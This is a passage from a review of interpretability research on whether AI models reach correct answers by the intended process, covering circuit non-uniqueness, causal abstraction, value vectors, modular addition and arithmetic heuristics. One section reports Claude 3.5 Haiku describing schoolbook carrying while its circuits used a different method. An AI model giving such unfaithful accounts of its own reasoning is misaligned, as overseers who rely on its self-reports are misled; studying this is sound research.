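Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In this network they found 85 *circuits*, here meaning parts that still compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit allowed, on average, about 536 different interpretations of the logical steps its neurons carried out.

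They then started from algorithms instead of circuits. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had such matches, so this criterion could not establish which one the network uses.

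The problem got worse as networks grew, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. It shrank when one network had to learn several logical functions at once, though only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ from such small networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models would have to show why. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. Alternative groups that would also work were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

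More demanding experiments can rule out some alternative explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only one of these nodes reproduces every answer. But if a researcher sets the input to 0 and forces B to 1, the full network outputs 1, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Intervening on each node in this way rules out both single-node circuits and leaves the circuit with both nodes as the only explanation.

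Testers may also not need a unique explanation. A tester who wants to know whether a model chose a shape by position or size doesn't need to know exactly which attention heads carried the information, as long as the model uses position in every explanation that survives the tests. Two possible circuits in different parts of the model would both support the intended rule if they do the same thing, but not if they follow different rules.

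He and colleagues show when experiments can settle a limited claim like this. The answer depends on *D*\*, the average information per intervention, in the best-designed experiment, that distinguishes the model from the closest network for which the claim is false. If *D*\* is zero, no amount of data will establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error rate of α takes at least ln(1/α)/*D*\* interventions on average, or about 30 when α = 0.05 and *D*\* = 0.1. They applied the method to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits. Those claims concerned tasks such as recalling facts, which are simpler than grid puzzles.

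### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction needs a map from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, and a flexible enough map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden states lose no information about the input.

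Their experiments went further than the theorem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stored the order in which the names appeared and used it to choose a name. With a neural network as the map, the researchers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing and couldn't do the task.

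Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In one of their experiments, a trained map had low accuracy on sentences with names it had not seen, which suggests that testing maps on new inputs can expose overfitting. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. For the puzzle with two shapes, researchers could train the map on some colours and sizes and test it on others. They could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. If the map scored just as well there, its score would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

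Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to compute much themselves. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the variable along a direction, and researchers have found that models represent some features in other ways. A linear map could miss such a feature even if the model used it. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they recommend deciding case by case.

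### Models that outsiders cannot open

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only as an online service. Mondorf and colleagues studied only open-weight models, partly so that others could reproduce their results. The three models whose rules Beger and colleagues graded by hand are all closed, so only Anthropic could use patching to test whether Claude solved the middle-colour puzzle by sorting the rarest values.

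## What internal studies have found behind similar outputs

Researchers have used these methods mostly on tasks much simpler than grid puzzles, such as adding two numbers or continuing a short pattern. For such tasks, they can work out in advance what each possible procedure would compute, then look for signs of it inside the network. The procedure they find may be a shortcut, a general procedure that differs from the intended one, or a mixture of partial rules.

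### Values with and without an instruction

When discussing procedural validity, Ye and colleagues cite an example about values. A chatbot might advise someone to work for a promotion because training gave it a tendency to favour achievement, or because it was following instructions to do so. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same internal parts are involved in both cases.

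They worked mainly with three open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, security and benevolence. The models answered questions from a set of 26,334 that people had put to chatbots, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. It agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample of 300. For each value, the researchers then calculated a *value vector*:

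*v* = average hidden state when the answer expresses the value − average hidden state when it doesn't.

They did this once with no instructions, which gave an *intrinsic* vector, and once with instructions that told the model it held the value, which gave a *prompted* vector. The two vectors for a value pointed partly in the same direction in every layer. The researchers also looked for neurons that push the hidden state along these vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, neurons that served both intrinsic and prompted expression outnumbered those specific to either kind at every cut-off they used.

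To find out what the vectors do, Han and colleagues added them to the model's hidden states while it filled in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which asks how much the respondent resembles various people. They then repeated the experiment after subtracting from each vector the part that lay along the other. For example, if one vector were (3, 4) and the other pointed along (1, 0), the first would become (0, 4). The table shows how much each addition raised the score for the target value in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

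| Vector added | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vectors kept about 73% of their effect without their overlap with the intrinsic vectors, which kept 27%. When the model answered the same items in its own words, both kept about half. So prompted and intrinsic expression each rely partly on their own mechanisms, but how much those mechanisms matter depends on the test's format.

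Amplifying neurons instead of adding vectors gave similar results in the two larger models, where the shared neurons had the biggest effect. In the smallest model, amplifying any of the neuron groups lowered the average score, so the neuron results may not hold for every model.

The shared directions seem to represent the meaning of the values. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The shared directions roughly reproduced this arrangement, but the directions that separate prompted from intrinsic expression did not.

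Instructions add much the same thing for every value. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten difference vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. Adding the average of these vectors to the hidden states also made a model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, a task unrelated to values. The prompted vectors therefore appear to encode a general tendency to follow instructions. They also led to less varied wording. For the value of achievement, answers produced with the prompted vector often contained "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while answers produced with the intrinsic vector more often contained "work" and "project".

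When a model is given a persona before a questionnaire, a high score for security may partly reflect how well the model follows instructions, and another model could get the same score without a persona. The experiment also doesn't show what a score refers to in a model, a question Lin raises about human questionnaires. A person who agrees with "I worry about the future" has a sense of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and no one has established that language models have these. Han and colleagues found internal states that change a model's scores, but those states need not resemble a person's values.

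The study has little direct bearing on tests of reasoning. A values questionnaire has no correct answers, so neither process is a shortcut to one. To learn whether a correct answer came from the intended process, researchers need a task with correct answers and more than one way to reach them.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Addition on a clock face is such a task. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the numbers go round in a circle of 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks only on this kind of sum, called modular addition, with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks were simple versions of the type used for language models. The researchers compared two networks that answered every sum correctly.

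Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles. One used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1.

The other network used a method called the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point inside the circle halfway between the two numbers. The pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

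That weakness leaves a trace in the logits. If θ is the angle between the two numbers, then for the correct answer

Clock logit ∝ 1, Pizza logit ∝ |cos(θ/2)|.

The Clock algorithm should give the correct answer the same logit whatever the two numbers are. The Pizza algorithm's logit should be highest when the numbers are the same, fall to 71% of that value when they are a quarter-turn apart, and reach zero when they are opposite. When the researchers isolated each of the second network's three main circles, the full Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

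Isolating circles was also an intervention, because it deleted the rest of the network's information about the numbers. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and it failed completely for certain distances between the numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network still got 100%. The Pizza network normally avoids errors because its circles arrange the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

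Both methods are general rather than shortcuts, and they give the same answers. A network that gets all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums right has no further items to fail on, so only its internals and logits show which method it uses.

Small design choices affected which method a network learned. Attention makes it easier to multiply quantities, which the Clock algorithm requires, and networks that relied more on attention tended to learn that algorithm. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Many used neither, since only 34% of the trained one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, represented the numbers as circles. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of the rest for later work.

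*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different the two algorithms are. It argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only positive whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour.

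The two papers can both be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. The networks combine two numbers on one circle differently, but they combine evidence from several circles in the same way. Anyone claiming that a model uses "the same process" a test is meant to measure therefore has to specify the level of detail. For example, both networks would satisfy a theory of arithmetic that required only narrowing down the answer from several remainders, but only one would satisfy a theory that required adding angles.

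### How language models add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models were two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B. All the problems used numbers that are each a single token.

Using only arithmetic problems the model got right, the researchers first located the parts involved by activation patching, which replaces the model's internal values on one problem with those from another, such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured using the correct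 answer's logit. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for each of the four operations.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules, called heuristics. One of them was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of all numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a feature of one number, such as whether it was even. Several rules together can determine the answer, although no single one does. In a made-up example, one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, gets support from all three.

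Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. To test whether the rules matter, they removed all the neurons for one type of rule. On sums to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other sums. The drop was only partial because other rules also supported the answer. Removing the neurons for several rules that applied to a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

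The model's errors came from the same process. The sums it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the sums it got right, so it did not lack rules. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, because some either failed to respond when they should have or favoured the right number too weakly.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a robust algorithm and memorisation. It also doesn't quite fit the definition of a shortcut. Each rule is cruder than a shortcut because it can't give an answer on its own, but the rules depend on the size and remainders of the numbers, which are relevant to arithmetic. Together they form an approximate method that works for most sums in the range tested. A person who knows how to carry and borrow can apply the same steps to numbers of any length, but the experiment gives no reason to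 expect the heuristics to extend that far.

Two features of the study may have favoured this conclusion. The researchers defined the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the sums that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the sums the rule covers. The models also processed a number like 226 as one token, whereas the schoolbook method needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. Small networks trained only on addition have learned to carry, developing separate parts for adding the digits, detecting sums of 10 or more and adding the carried 1.

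Other evidence points to a more orderly process in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a generalised helix. On a simple helix, which is shaped like a spiral staircase, a number's position round the circle repeats at regular intervals, as its last digit does, while its height increases with its size. Causal experiments gave strong evidence that the models use the helix to add and subtract. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by using the Clock algorithm to combine their helices.

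The two accounts differ on whether the models use a single algorithm, but they may overlap. A neuron that detects a number's position on the circle would respond to its remainder, and one that detects its height would respond to its approximate size. Nikankin and colleagues found both kinds of pattern. They had already considered the periodic features reported in earlier work on addition to be part of a wider set of heuristics. For a tester, the difference between the accounts matters most outside the range studied. An algorithm should keep working where its number representations remain accurate, while a set of learned rules should fail wherever training left gaps.

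### A correct explanation of an unused method

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internals with its own account of them, whereas the models in the studies above only gave answers. Anthropic researchers studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku by circuit tracing, a method for mapping how internal features influence one another to produce an output. For addition, they found parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that worked out its last digit exactly. But when asked how it had reached its answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying.

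The two paths can together produce a correct answer without carrying. In an invented example, 47 + 28, if one path puts the total between 70 and 79 and the other finds that 7 + 8 ends in 5, the only possible answer is 75. This works whenever the estimate correctly narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, because they contain each last digit exactly once. The method is therefore an alternative to carrying rather than a shortcut that suits only a few sums. Whether it is fully general depends on how accurate the estimate remains for larger numbers.

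Even wrong answers might not reveal the method. If the correct sum is 75, someone who forgot to carry the 1 would answer 65, and so would a solver whose estimate was ten too low. An answer of 85 would suggest a bad estimate, but a good adder makes few errors of any kind.

The model's explanation was correct, since carrying does give the right total, and it agreed with the answer, but it was unfaithful because the model had not used the process it described. Under the grading that Beger and colleagues used for the ConceptARC rules, it would have counted as correct-intended. The estimates of *c*, the share of items on which a model finds the intended rule, are based on the assumption that a model that states the rule has found and used it. If models sometimes state a textbook rule after solving a puzzle another way, those estimates are too high. The addition case doesn't show how often that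 happens with grid puzzles, which rarely have a standard explanation that a model could have learned from its training text.

### Patterns that need variables

Other studies have found processes closer to what tests of abstract reasoning are meant to measure. Suppose a model reads "cat pen cat, sun key sun, jar fig" and must give the next word. The intended rule is that the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "jar". A solver can apply this rule to any words by treating the positions as variables, A B A, and ignoring what the words mean.

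Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B infers abstract rules. They identified three kinds of attention head that work one after another:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* convert words into variables according to how the words relate to each other. In the example, "jar" becomes A and "fig" becomes B.
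2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern of variables. After A B A, A B A and A B, the next variable is A.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word the variable stands for and predict it, in this case "jar".

This process should work for words the model has never seen in such a pattern, because the middle step doesn't depend on the specific words. A correct answer alone would be much weaker evidence for this process, since a solver that copied the word two places back would also answer "jar". If the mechanism works as described, it comes close to meeting a construct standard for abstract reasoning, and is not a shortcut or a bag of heuristics.

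Taylor Webb, who had defended GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the letter-string dispute, co-wrote the paper. The finding supports his side's view that language models can reason with abstract relations. But it concerns one model and simple rules, and a model with such a mechanism may still not use it on a particular puzzle. ConceptARC puzzles also require concepts such as inside and outside, for which variables alone are not enough.

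The same network can switch processes during training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task. When the training data had a small vocabulary and few rules, the networks first solved the task with a non-symbolic method based on first-order statistics, which usually means the frequencies of single items rather than relations between them. They developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training. This resembles *grokking*, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has learned its training examples.

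A tester who saw only correct answers might have given the network the same score before and after the change. More training doesn't always bring such a change. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training, beginning with the earliest that was good at arithmetic. Heuristics were already the main source of correct answers in that copy and remained so until training ended.

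### Which concepts a model represents abstractly

A model may form an abstract version of some concepts and not others. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for internal representations that stay the same when only the format of a problem changes. For example, "hot is to cold as tall is to what?" needs the concept of an antonym whether the model writes the answer or chooses it from a list.

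Earlier research had extracted *function vectors* from models. These are compact representations of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Opiełka and colleagues found that these vectors changed with the format, so they contain more than the concept. By comparing which problems had similar activations, the researchers identified a small set of attention heads whose output stayed the same across formats. They call these outputs *concept vectors*. They could also use them to guide the model's behaviour, which is causal evidence that the vectors matter.

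A model's concept vectors sometimes represented the right concept even when its final answer was wrong. This is the reverse of a shortcut, and a test that scored only answers would underestimate how often the model had identified the relation. In the accuracy formula, such an error lowers *a*, the success rate in applying a rule, rather than *c*.

Opiełka and colleagues found no such stable representation for the more abstract concepts "previous" and "next". They link this to models' difficulty generalising on problems that use these concepts. Letter-string puzzles depend on both, since a solver has to know which letter comes next in whatever alphabet the puzzle uses. If a model represents "next" only for the ordinary alphabet, its accuracy should fall when the alphabet is altered, as Lewis and Mitchell found. But Opiełka and colleagues searched only for linear representations, so a model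 could still represent "next" in another form or work out the order from each prompt.

Llama3-8B combines many partial rules to answer a single sum, while the models in the analogy study seem to have a general representation for one kind of relation and none for another. An average score over both kinds of analogy problem would hide that difference and be a poor guide to how a model would do on a new set with more problems about order.

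### Keeping track of who believes what

Tests of theory of mind have led to a similar dispute over shortcuts. Ye and colleagues describe early studies by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched or outperformed children on false-belief stories like the one about Anna's keys. Other researchers then found that small changes to the stories often made models fail, which suggested that the models had relied on brittle rules. The models may instead represent beliefs well enough but lack the common sense to see what a changed story implies, for example that someone can see into a transparent box.

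In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues looked for the mechanism models use to answer questions about a character's belief. They propose that a model retrieves information it stored earlier in the story. In the example of Anna's keys, the model would store a link between Anna, the keys and the drawer, then use it when the question mentions Anna.

Retrieval of this kind could be part of a general method, or part of the shortcut described earlier if the model always retrieves an object's first location. A model that tracks beliefs should update the stored link when Anna sees Ben move the keys. To test this with patching, a researcher could run the model on a version in which Anna sees Ben move the keys to the bag, then copy only the information about what she saw into the run on the original story. The answer should change from "the drawer"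 to "the bag" if the model uses what Anna saw, and stay the same if it uses the keys' first location.

The favourable result would show that the model's answer depends on a record of what each character has seen, which is most of what a false-belief test is meant to measure. It would not settle whether the model has a theory of mind in a human sense.

### Processes that run through written steps

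Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Pythia, GPT-J and Claude 3.5 Haiku are not reasoning models. In the arithmetic experiments by Nikankin and colleagues, the answer also had to be the next token, so the model could not write out any steps. A reasoning model given 47 + 28 could write that 7 + 8 is 15, put down the 5, carry the 1 and add 4 + 2 + 1. It might still use heuristics for each small sum, but the written steps would bring its overall method closer to the schoolbook one. Findings about single-step addition are therefore weak evidence about how a reasoning model adds when it writes out its steps.

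Researchers can also edit the model's written steps to carry 0 instead of 1, then let the model continue. An answer of 65 would mean that the result depends on the written carry. If the model still answered 75, it might have noticed and corrected the mistake, or worked out the total before writing any of the steps. Patching the activations from before the first step could help decide between these explanations.
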